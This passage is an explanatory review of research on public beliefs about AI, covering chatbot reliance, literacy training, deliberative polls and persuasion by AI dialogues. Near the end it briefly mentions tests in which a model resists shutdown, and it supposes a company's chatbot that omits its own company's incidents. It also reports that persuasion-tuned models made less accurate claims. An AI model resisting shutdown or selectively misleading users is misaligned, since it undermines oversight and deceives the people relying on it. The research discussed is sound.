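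The congressional elections were also less than two months away. The House was due to sit for only four more days before them, and many Democrats talked about AI as something they would deal with in 2027 if they won. Some blamed Republicans for doing nothing. They could still be sincere, since a politician can believe in a danger and also see an advantage in talking about it. The elections could also discourage such statements, because industry groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on campaigns.

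Researchers could test the electoral explanation by comparing senators who were up for re-election in November 2026 with the roughly two-thirds who weren't. If the second group spoke out as readily as the first, the coming election probably wasn't the main cause. The test would be imperfect because Reuters names two senators in the second group, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, as possible candidates for president in 2028.

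One senior Democrat on a House committee spoke to Solender anonymously, and so had less reason to please voters. The lawmaker thought that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility, but still supported a special committee on AI, because its members could learn about the subject and save other lawmakers' staff the work. This lawmaker's support for the committee was therefore not a sign of belief in the danger.

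By 4 December, none of the major proposals had become law. The bill from Lieu and Moran would let regulators respond to a dangerous system in steps, from limiting what it can do to shutting it down completely, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In September, Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on another bill, which Hindustan Times reports would require developers to test their models with government experts. Writing a detailed bill takes more work than posting on X, so these bills are somewhat better evidence of conviction than most of September's statements. But Klobuchar's bill is about nuclear and biological threats enabled by AI, and a member of Congress can support it without thinking that extinction is likely.

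## Facts given to users and voters about reliability, jobs and the environment

A user's belief that a chatbot answered correctly is much easier to check than a lawmaker's belief about extinction from AI. Researchers have also told the public about AI's effects on jobs and the environment, but they mostly asked people questions with no known answer.

### How well users can tell when a chatbot is right

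For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Americans questions, each with a chatbot's answer and usually its explanation. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it internally gives to its answer. Chatbots don't normally display this number, so users have to judge from the wording.

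The researchers used two measures. For calibration, they grouped answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers × |average confidence − share right|)

Suppose a user is 90% confident in half of the answers, and 60% of those are right. She is 50% confident in the other half, and 50% of those are right. Her calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0, or 15 percentage points.

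The second measure was discrimination, which is how often confidence is higher in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect discrimination gives 100%. The three models scored between 75% and 78%, while users who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. These users also had larger calibration errors than the models, mostly because they were too confident in the answers.

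Some of that overconfidence may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A user who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident. But this doesn't explain why users were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

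Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. People were also less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, users' confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation, because no participant saw matched wording throughout, but it suggests that a chatbot accurately expressing its doubts would correct many of its users' mistaken beliefs about its answers.

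The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, though. Most people knew too little about the subjects to do better than the chatbot. Across these experiments, participants chose the chatbot's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the chatbot was right 39% of the time. A user who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a way to find a better one.

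The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, so the results don't show how much people overestimate current chatbots. The effect of longer explanations is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on how people read.

### How a warning can make people reject correct answers

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice from an AI system, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure both, and describes appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A fall in trust alone doesn't show that reliance has become more appropriate.

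A true warning about a chatbot's reliability can make a user less accurate, because rejecting an answer helps only when her own is more likely to be right. Suppose a chatbot gives her 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and that she would be right half the time without it. If she accepts everything, she gets 80 right. If the warning makes her reject 20 answers at random, she loses about 16 right answers and gets 10 of the 20 right herself, which leaves her with 74. If she can spot some of the errors, and 12 of the 20 answers she rejects are wrong, she ends up with 82.

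Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read either this text or only its general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

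In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave 131 people image-sorting tasks, such as telling real photographs from fake ones, with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. They gave some participants neutral instructions and told others to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students diagnosed an invented disease by judging which of two cell colours was more common in a sample. A supposed AI system gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 samples. One group was told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third was given no figure.

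| | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected correct advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puppart and Aru: introduction only | 56% | 19% |
| Puppart and Aru: full text | 49% | 37% |
| Peters and Scharlau: neutral instructions | 46% | 14% |
| Peters and Scharlau: told to be sceptical | 44% | 15% |
| Vicente and Matute: no figure | 29% | about 1% |
| Vicente and Matute: told 20% was wrong | 13% | about 2% |

All three experiments had correct answers. The Estonian students who read the full text were worse at deciding when to use ChatGPT, making the right choice about 57% of the time, compared with about 62% for the others. Only the rise in rejected correct answers was statistically significant, and the sample was tiny. But half of the suggestions in the test were wrong, which favoured distrust. If nine in ten had been right and the students had behaved the same way, those who read the full text would have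 scored about 62% and the others about 77%.

Distrust didn't help the students much, partly because the puzzles were hard. Across both groups, students rejected wrong suggestions 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time.

In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, the instruction to be sceptical changed very little. On a more sensitive measure of performance, it slightly reduced the benefit of correct advice and had no clear effect on the harm from wrong advice. Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers that chatbots display, though they mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. They also found that trust and reliance do not always change together. Participants reported less trust after a period of much worse advice,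 but once the advice recovered, they performed as well with it as before.

The warning worked much better in Vicente and Matute's experiment, probably because the task was easy. The students had already passed a practice test, so those who doubted the advice could see the answer by looking at the sample. The effect was clear only in the second half of the trials with advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. However, the group told that 80% of the advice was correct accepted 20% of the wrong advice, which was too close to the 13% in the group warned about errors to show a difference. In a third experiment, people who received a general warning still made more errors than people who had no AI advice.

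The warned students made better decisions even though their belief about the error rate was less accurate. On average, they thought 27% of the recommendations had been wrong, while those who received no figure said 22%. The true share was 17%. Overestimating errors can be useful when it makes people check and checking is easy, but it could do harm in a task where they can't check.

Encouraging people to follow AI advice can also look like improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people made appropriate choices about AI advice 61.8% of the time when they saw a single overall recommendation, and 66.9% of the time when they saw more detailed advice with explanations. But the second group was more willing to follow the advice, not better at spotting its errors. The AI was right in 75% of cases, so someone who always followed it would have done better than either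 group.

### Training people to check

Practice may work better than a warning. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15. Two days before the test, some had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the result and revising the prompt. The test used different tasks from the workshop. Pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, and each problem came with a suggested prompt that either contained the necessary details or left some out.

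The workshop group accepted 52% of the poor prompts, while the control group accepted 67%. The gap was smaller for good prompts (74% and 79%) and could easily be due to chance. After using a poor prompt, the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

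These results suggest that the pupils became more selective, but the evidence isn't strong. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also slightly reduced acceptance of good prompts, and its effects on good and poor prompts didn't differ statistically significantly. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted.

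The pupils' questionnaire answers about AI barely changed after the workshop and didn't predict how well they did. A researcher who had asked only about trust and knowledge would have missed the improvement. Self-ratings can also be misleading. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study in which ChatGPT users overestimated how well they had done, especially those who considered themselves more AI-literate. In contrast, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that users with higher chatbot literacy were better at finding the right answer when a chatbot misled them, though the literacy may not have been the cause.

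Training can also make people cautious about some uses and not others. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, tested a short animation and a set of images on 592 Australian adults without university education. Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, but not lower-risk ones. However, the trial measured intentions, and asking a chatbot a higher-risk question isn't always a mistake.

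### What voters knew about robots and AI, and what they were told

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The survey began with factual questions and paid people for correct answers. Only about 12% came within five of the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high. Asked whether language models work by prediction, by a fixed set of rules or through an intelligence that replicates the human brain, about 24% correctly chose prediction. Random guessing would have given 33%, so many people probably held a wrong idea about language models rather than guessing.

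About two-thirds also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Battiston and colleagues call the public overly pessimistic, but this expectation is a forecast that the survey can't show to be wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictional politician, or no statement, without telling them the correct answers. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined both.

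| Statement | Change in share who want politicians to intervene (percentage points) | Change in share who mention job losses (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Among people shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The statements had no clear effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition about AI by about 3 percentage points.

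So people's policy views changed without anyone correcting their facts, but the change seems to have faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. If the groups were of similar size, the margin of error for comparing two of them was about 5 percentage points. The researchers would therefore probably have noticed if the original 9-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups had lasted, but they could have missed a smaller one.

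Telling half of the participants the true number of robots and asking everyone again two months later would have shown whether a correction lasts.

### Opposite messages about AI and the environment

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,142 American adults. Some read that AI could reduce energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% when combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that AI would use as much electricity as Ireland if Google added it to every search. Each message cited either scientific research or a news article, and a control group read nothing.

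Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average rating was 8.5. The positive message raised the rating by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. The source cited made almost no difference. For example, the negative message lowered ratings by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited the news.

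This scale had no correct answer, but at least one group must have moved away from the truth on average, because the two groups started from about the same place and moved in opposite directions. The messages were compatible, since AI could save energy in buildings while chatbots use a lot of it. Someone who read both would have had better evidence than someone who read only one.

All the messages also made people feel less informed, by about 4 to 5 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people hadn't previously reconciled AI's energy use with its potential to save energy. If so, feeling less informed was an improvement, because people had realised the question was more complicated than they'd thought.

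Policy views changed less than beliefs. The negative message raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by only 5.4 points. The positive message raised support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, but it was about energy use in buildings, so it was directly relevant to the subsidy. People answered all these questions straight after reading the messages, so we don't know whether any of the changes lasted.

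### Using AI before stating a view

Using an AI system gives people a different kind of evidence. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts do three work tasks in July 2023. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

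The people encouraged to use ChatGPT were no more worried about losing their own jobs. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. They also supported government training programmes more strongly.

None of these questions had a correct answer that the researchers could use. Someone who tries ChatGPT can learn whether it is good at improving emails, and most users rated it as useful. But a chatbot would probably be good at emails whether or not AI threatens humanity, so this experience has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for that question and should hardly have changed anyone's answer. People may have let their good impression of the tool influence their view of AI as a whole. Hands-on experience might correct beliefs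 about a chatbot's abilities, but to test this, Haslberger and colleagues would have needed to ask people to predict its performance and then measure it.

The extra support for training is harder to explain by self-interest, because people's fears for their own jobs hadn't increased. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought others would need help. They proposed this as an alternative to their original predictions and didn't test it directly.

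### Why policy views can stay the same after a correction

Haslberger and colleagues also describe a series of studies by Zhang (2022), in which information about the risk of automation changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. Thal found a similar result among candidates for US state legislatures.

Policy preferences depend on values, costs and beliefs about what works, and learning one fact may not change any of them. Suppose a voter thinks half the jobs in her town are at risk from automation, then learns that the figure is one in five. If she thinks a retraining scheme is worth its cost whenever more than one job in ten is at risk, she should keep supporting it. Another voter might accept the new figure and still oppose the scheme because he thinks employers should pay for it.

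Facts should matter more when they bear directly on a choice, as the true level of welfare spending did for the students in Kuklinski and colleagues' study. The larger effect of Brodeur and colleagues' positive message on subsidies is consistent with this, although that message was also selective.

Policy views are therefore a poor test of whether people have learned anything. A researcher who looked only at policy views would conclude that Zhang's participants learned nothing and that Battiston and colleagues' participants learned something from an invented politician.

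In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that would show each of 1,500 people one video, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated economic idea. Participants would then answer questions about jobs, incomes, redistribution and AI regulation. The registration includes no results. Most of the planned belief questions appear to be forecasts, so adding a few questions with known answers would help show whether the videos made people's beliefs more accurate.

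## Opposing news, balanced deliberation and conversations with AI systems

Most of the experiments on users and voters gave people one short message and tested them soon afterwards. Researchers have also tried supplying much more information by paying people to follow news from the other political side, bringing people together to discuss balanced material with experts, and having AI systems argue with people about their beliefs. Only the group discussions were about AI. The news experiments were about American politics, and the conversations with AI systems were mostly about conspiracy theories, politics and health, so neither can show directly how people would respond to information about AI risk.

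### Following the other side on Twitter

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. Democrats received 24 messages a day from conservative politicians, commentators and news organisations, and Republicans received 24 from liberal ones. To find out who was reading, the researchers paid up to $18 more for weekly quizzes about the messages.

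They measured people's views with ten statements about policy issues, on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. At the end of the month, Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative than similar Republicans who hadn't. Democrats were 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The researchers also estimated a much larger effect, 0.60 points, among Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. This estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the whole group's shift to the 17% with perfect scores and assumes that people who read only some of the messages weren't affected.

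Bail and colleagues measured opinions and didn't try to correct factual errors. They report no survey after the month ended, so we don't know whether the shift lasted.

### Watching CNN instead of Fox News

In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried something similar with television, and people's views moved towards the other side. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative network, and very little of its more liberal rivals. They then asked who would watch CNN for pay, and randomly chose some of the volunteers to do so for four weeks at $15 an hour. The paid viewers correctly answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 quiz questions about the programmes.

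Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the experiment included 763 people, of whom 304 were paid and watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week. Afterwards, they differed from the other 459 in several ways:

| Belief or opinion | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Other countries controlled the pandemic better than the United States | +6 |
| Joe Biden would end police funding | −6 |
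| Support for voting by mail | +7 |

Their ratings of Donald Trump also fell by about 3 points, but the researchers found no effect on how people voted. The second row looks like a correction, because Biden had publicly opposed ending police funding. The third row, however, is a policy view.

Broockman and Kalla attribute some of the change to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out the rest. Filtering can mislead people even if every report is true. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a politician has made a serious mistake, and then hears nothing about it for a month. If her network reports 90% of such mistakes, her credence should fall to 9%, because silence is ten times as likely if there was no mistake. If the network reports only 20% of its own side's mistakes, her credence should fall only to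 44%. A viewer who doesn't know about the filtering will be far too confident that nothing went wrong.

Some of the paid viewers seem to have noticed the filtering, because they became less likely to think that Fox News would discuss something bad that Trump had done. But CNN filtered too, and gave less coverage to successes such as the agreements between Israel and two Arab states. A viewer who switches networks gets a different selection of facts, but has to watch both to get more varied evidence.

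The first follow-up survey began three days after the payments stopped, and another followed several months later. Most viewers had gone back to Fox News. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, Kalla considers the later data inconclusive, and many of the effects appear to have faded. This is unsurprising, since the viewers were again hearing Fox's selection of facts.

### Why the two experiments came out differently

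CNN viewers spent hours each week on news programmes, which covered events that Fox had barely mentioned. Twitter users read short messages, many from politicians and commentators, which probably contained more opinion and fewer new facts. The researchers also measured different things. Broockman and Kalla asked about subjects in the news that month, while Bail and colleagues measured general views on social policy, which a month of news might not affect even if people learned a lot from it.

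The volunteers also differed. Before the random draw, everyone in the CNN experiment had agreed to watch the channel, so the viewers most hostile to CNN had probably dropped out, whereas the Twitter users signed up without knowing what they would see.

A third experiment supports the explanation based on content. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* describes a two-month Facebook trial in which people who saw opposing news outlets became less hostile to the other side. But hostility differs from policy opinion, so the Facebook result doesn't contradict the Twitter one. Bail and colleagues couldn't identify what caused the Republican shift, but mention that seeing more politics of any kind might have. The comparison suggests that a sceptic of AI risk would learn more from detailed reporting of test results than from a stream of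 posts by worried researchers, though nobody has tested this.

### Do corrections backfire?

The Republican shift is a backfire effect, in which people move away from the view a message supports. Such effects would be a serious problem for anyone trying to correct beliefs about AI risk. The best-known early case was about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Bail and colleagues note that two later studies of factual corrections failed to reproduce such findings.

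Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested for backlash in three large survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. They found no evidence of it, even in conditions where theories predicted it.

Another worry is that a correction makes a false claim more familiar by repeating it. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a 2025 review, describes how a person might store "the vaccine is dangerous" with a mental label marking it as false, then lose the label and keep the claim. The review concludes that backfire is uncommon but possible, particularly when someone repeats a false claim without clearly marking it as false. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a 2026 experiment with invented news stories, found that readers relied less on a retracted claim when the correction explicitly reminded them of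 it, which is the opposite of what the familiarity theory predicts.

A more common problem is that corrections work only partly. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) describes considerable evidence that people keep using false information in their reasoning after a correction. If an early story about a dangerous AI model turns out to be wrong, many readers will probably remain somewhat more afraid of the model than the evidence justifies, but few should become more afraid because of the correction.

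### How a deliberative poll works

People who watch the other side's news may judge it alone, whereas participants in a deliberative poll discuss both sides with other people and can question experts. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed the method in the late 1980s, and organisers have used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Democracy Technologies.

The organisers select a random sample meant to represent the population and survey it. Participants then receive briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the original survey again. A control group takes both surveys without attending.

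Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these events about AI, usually with technology companies:

| Date | Company partners | Participants | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Meta | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Chatbots |
| October 2024 | Meta | People in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | AI agents |
| November 2025 | Meta | 319 Americans | AI glasses and other wearable devices |
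| November 2025 | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal | 503 people in the United States and India | AI agents |

The two November groups may overlap, since the report on wearable devices at one point calls its own event the industry-wide forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another poll, held in October 2025, on Colorado's law on automated decisions. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado.

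Selection is less random in practice than in the description. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for the 2023 event, the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels. About a third were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the rest to the control group. Only 39% of those invited took part, or about one in ten of the people first interviewed. Weighting can correct for participants' age or education, but not for their being unusually willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

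This also weakens the comparison with the control group. The event's estimated effect is the participants' change minus the control group's change. If support for a rule rose by 8 points among participants and 3 among controls, the estimated effect would be 5 points. But controls only had to fill in a second survey, and 74% did, so they may have been less committed than the people who attended. Still, the two groups started with similar views in most countries. In Germany they differed on 13 of 36 proposals, but only slightly.

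### What participants learned about AI

The forums included a few factual questions, so the organisers could measure corrections. These are the shares of Americans who answered correctly before and after two of the events, as Chang and colleagues and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) report them:

| Question | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a "hallucination" is (a falsehood that a chatbot presents as fact) | 34% → 50% | 38% → 55% |
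| How chatbots work (2023) or how AI models learn (2025) | 30% → 37% | 40% → 47% |
| What data language models learn from | 20% → 24% | 12% → 13% |
| What "frontier AI" means | not asked | 51% → 79% |

People learned what terms mean much better than they learned how AI works. This is disappointing for anyone concerned about risk, because a person who can define "hallucination" may still believe that engineers write a chatbot's behaviour line by line, as some parliamentarians briefed by ControlAI did. That person may then expect engineers to be able to delete any dangerous behaviour they find.

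In 2023, correct answers rose most where "don't know" answers fell most. Chang and colleagues infer that people were learning new things and not necessarily giving up false beliefs. In Kuklinski and colleagues' terms, the forums mainly helped the uninformed, with less evidence that they helped the misinformed.

The 2025 report compares participants with the control group only before the event, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the same quiz twice. Retaking the quiz probably can't explain a rise of 28 points on frontier AI, but it could explain a rise of 7.

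### How opinions changed, and who set the questions

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives also rose in all ten groups, by between 1 percentage point (South Africa in 2024) and 12 (Turkey in 2024). Among Americans it rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025.

These rises aren't gains in knowledge, because a weekend of discussion hardly changes what AI does for someone, and there is no independently correct answer to how positive they should feel about it. But the share of Americans in the 2023 forum who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71% between the surveys, so some participants did gain experience with AI.

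Other statements were closer to facts. Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States in 2023. This tendency is well established, so these participants probably became more accurate. They also became less likely to agree that chatbots will make students lose the ability to think critically, but that statement is still a forecast.

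A company that pays for a forum on its own products has an interest in the result. As a precaution, advisory committees vetted the briefings, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists academics and independent groups who checked the material for the industry-wide forum. Meta sells AI glasses, but participants' opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 55% to 73%. About half of that rise matches a fall in "don't know" answers, so many people seem to have formed a view for the first time.

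The sponsors may have had more influence over which questions people discussed. The two guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) are how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Nobody can answer the second by saying that agents are too dangerous to release. The proposals on glasses dealt with privacy and control, not catastrophe. If a forum's agenda omits the worst risks, participants can come away with a more favourable view of AI even when the discussion of every proposal is balanced.

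Discussion can also introduce biases. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups tended to shift towards positions their members had voiced support for. The link was stronger when members justified their statements well, but no stronger when the arguments were new. Repeating a familiar argument adds little evidence, so some of these shifts may come from counting the same evidence twice. In the 2025 forum, an AI-assisted platform managed the discussions, and 20% of the participants agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

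### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Unlike a briefing for a group, a chatbot can address one person's particular reasons for a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI model then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to that evidence. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

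People may have listened because a machine has no obvious political party and being wrong in front of one isn't embarrassing. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. About half named a conspiracy theory, and the others named another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

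Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, from about 85 to 75 out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. The label made no significant difference. Of those told they had met an expert, 45% later wrote about a human and 21% suspected an AI, but the result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. They conclude that the facts lowered people's confidence, and that a human who could produce the same facts as calmly should be equally effective.

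The size of the drop is less certain than the comparison between labels, because everyone in this test discussed the belief they had named and the researchers excluded people who started below 50% confidence. People selected for high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time, whatever happens in between. Most participants remained fairly confident in their theory, so the conversations weakened false beliefs much more often than they removed them.

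### The same methods can mislead

Costello and colleagues chose beliefs that were almost certainly false and asked the AI to argue against them. The method doesn't include a check on which side is right. Suppose a conversation lowers confidence in a belief by 10 points, whether the belief is true or false. If 90% of the targeted beliefs are false, people move 8 points closer to the truth on average (9 points gained and 1 lost). If half are false, the average gain is zero.

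Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested something close to the second case. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms, and assigned the sides at random. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds of the opponent agreeing more with its side were 1.81 times as high as in debates between two people. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in about 64% of the cases where the two differed (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Because its sides were assigned at random, this advantage came from skill at persuasion rather than accuracy.

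In the other debates, people tended to end up more convinced of the side they had been assigned. They had spent ten minutes arguing for that side and may have persuaded themselves, so this may not be another backfire effect, although it looks like one.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and checked the models' factual claims. The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information, and the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. AI dialogues seem to be good at correcting people because they supply many relevant facts. But this also works when some of the facts are wrong, and users can't easily check so many claims during a conversation.

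A one-sided AI answer can affect people even without a conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health topics. Summaries that stressed benefits and summaries that stressed harms moved attitudes in opposite directions, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The benefit-focused summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the subject.

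### When a company's model describes the company's risks

Researchers don't seem to have published a controlled test of whether conversations with AI systems change beliefs about AI risk. The method would suit errors that anyone can check, such as the belief that a model never resists shutdown when tests show that it does. For beliefs about the chance of extinction, someone would first have to decide whether the model should argue for a higher or lower estimate, and the long debate among forecasters shows that informed people disagree about that.

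Many people will ask a chatbot about AI risk anyway, and the company that built it has an interest in the answer. The company may want users to think its products are safe, or investors to think they are extraordinarily powerful. It could influence the answers through training, instructions that users don't see, or the sources the model searches. It could do this without false statements. For example, a model that accurately described the company's safeguards but left out its security incidents would be filtering information much as the television networks did.

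Asking models from several companies is a partial remedy. The companies compete, so one has little reason to hide another's failures. But their models were trained on much of the same text, and the companies share some interests, such as avoiding expensive regulation. Agreement among five models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent reports.

Outsiders could measure this kind of bias. They would compile a list of documented incidents at two companies, ask each company's model about both, and count how many incidents it mentions. The results might look like this:

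| | Company A's incidents | Company B's incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model built by A | 60% | 80% |
| Model built by B | 70% | 66% |

Each model mentions fewer of its own company's incidents than its rival does, by 10 percentage points for A and 14 for B. A general test of accuracy would miss this because the two models have almost the same overall score, 70% and 68%. Comparing the models on the same incidents matters because some incidents are better known than others.

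Users may not notice the bias, particularly if the conversation leaves them feeling well informed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes a global survey in which 47% of participants said that talking to chatbots made them more certain of their beliefs. As with the welfare quiz and the Harvard talk, people who are more certain aren't necessarily more accurate.

Another option is to let an independent group choose what the chatbot draws on. Before the 2025 forum on AI glasses, participants could question a chatbot that Stanford had supplied only with the vetted briefing material and that wouldn't answer questions on anything else. About 57% used it. This approach limits how much a company can influence the answers, but it also prevents the chatbot from correcting errors or omissions in the briefing. Participants chose whether to use the chatbot, so if users learned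 more than the others, it might be because they were more interested to begin with.

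## Changing a belief compared with changing habits of thought

A person who gives up a conspiracy theory after arguing with a chatbot may believe the next one just as easily. Preventing that would require changing the person's habits of thought, not just one belief. Researchers have raised people's scores on questionnaires about such habits, but the evidence that the habits themselves improved is much weaker.

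### Three dispositions and how researchers measure them

Open-mindedness is a willingness to take seriously evidence and opinions that conflict with one's own views. Krumrei-Mancuso (2025) defines intellectual humility in *Intellectual Humility* as awareness of one's intellectual limitations and appropriate attentiveness to them.

Actively open-minded thinking takes more effort than humility. Building on the psychologist Jonathan Baron's work, *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test* (Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of thinking into searching as thoroughly as the importance of the question deserves, looking for reasons why one's preferred answer might be wrong, and being only as confident as the search justifies. A regulator who readily admits that she might be wrong about an AI model, but never looks for evidence against her view, is humble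 without being an actively open-minded thinker.

Most researchers measure these dispositions with questionnaires. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) used a humility scale in which people rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". A typical statement in questionnaires about actively open-minded thinking is "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", and people who disagree with it score higher.

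People can easily agree with such ideals without living up to them. Erceg and colleagues point out that people can give answers that flatter them, and that scores are often high. UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* describes an 11-item version as "not a measure of thinking itself".

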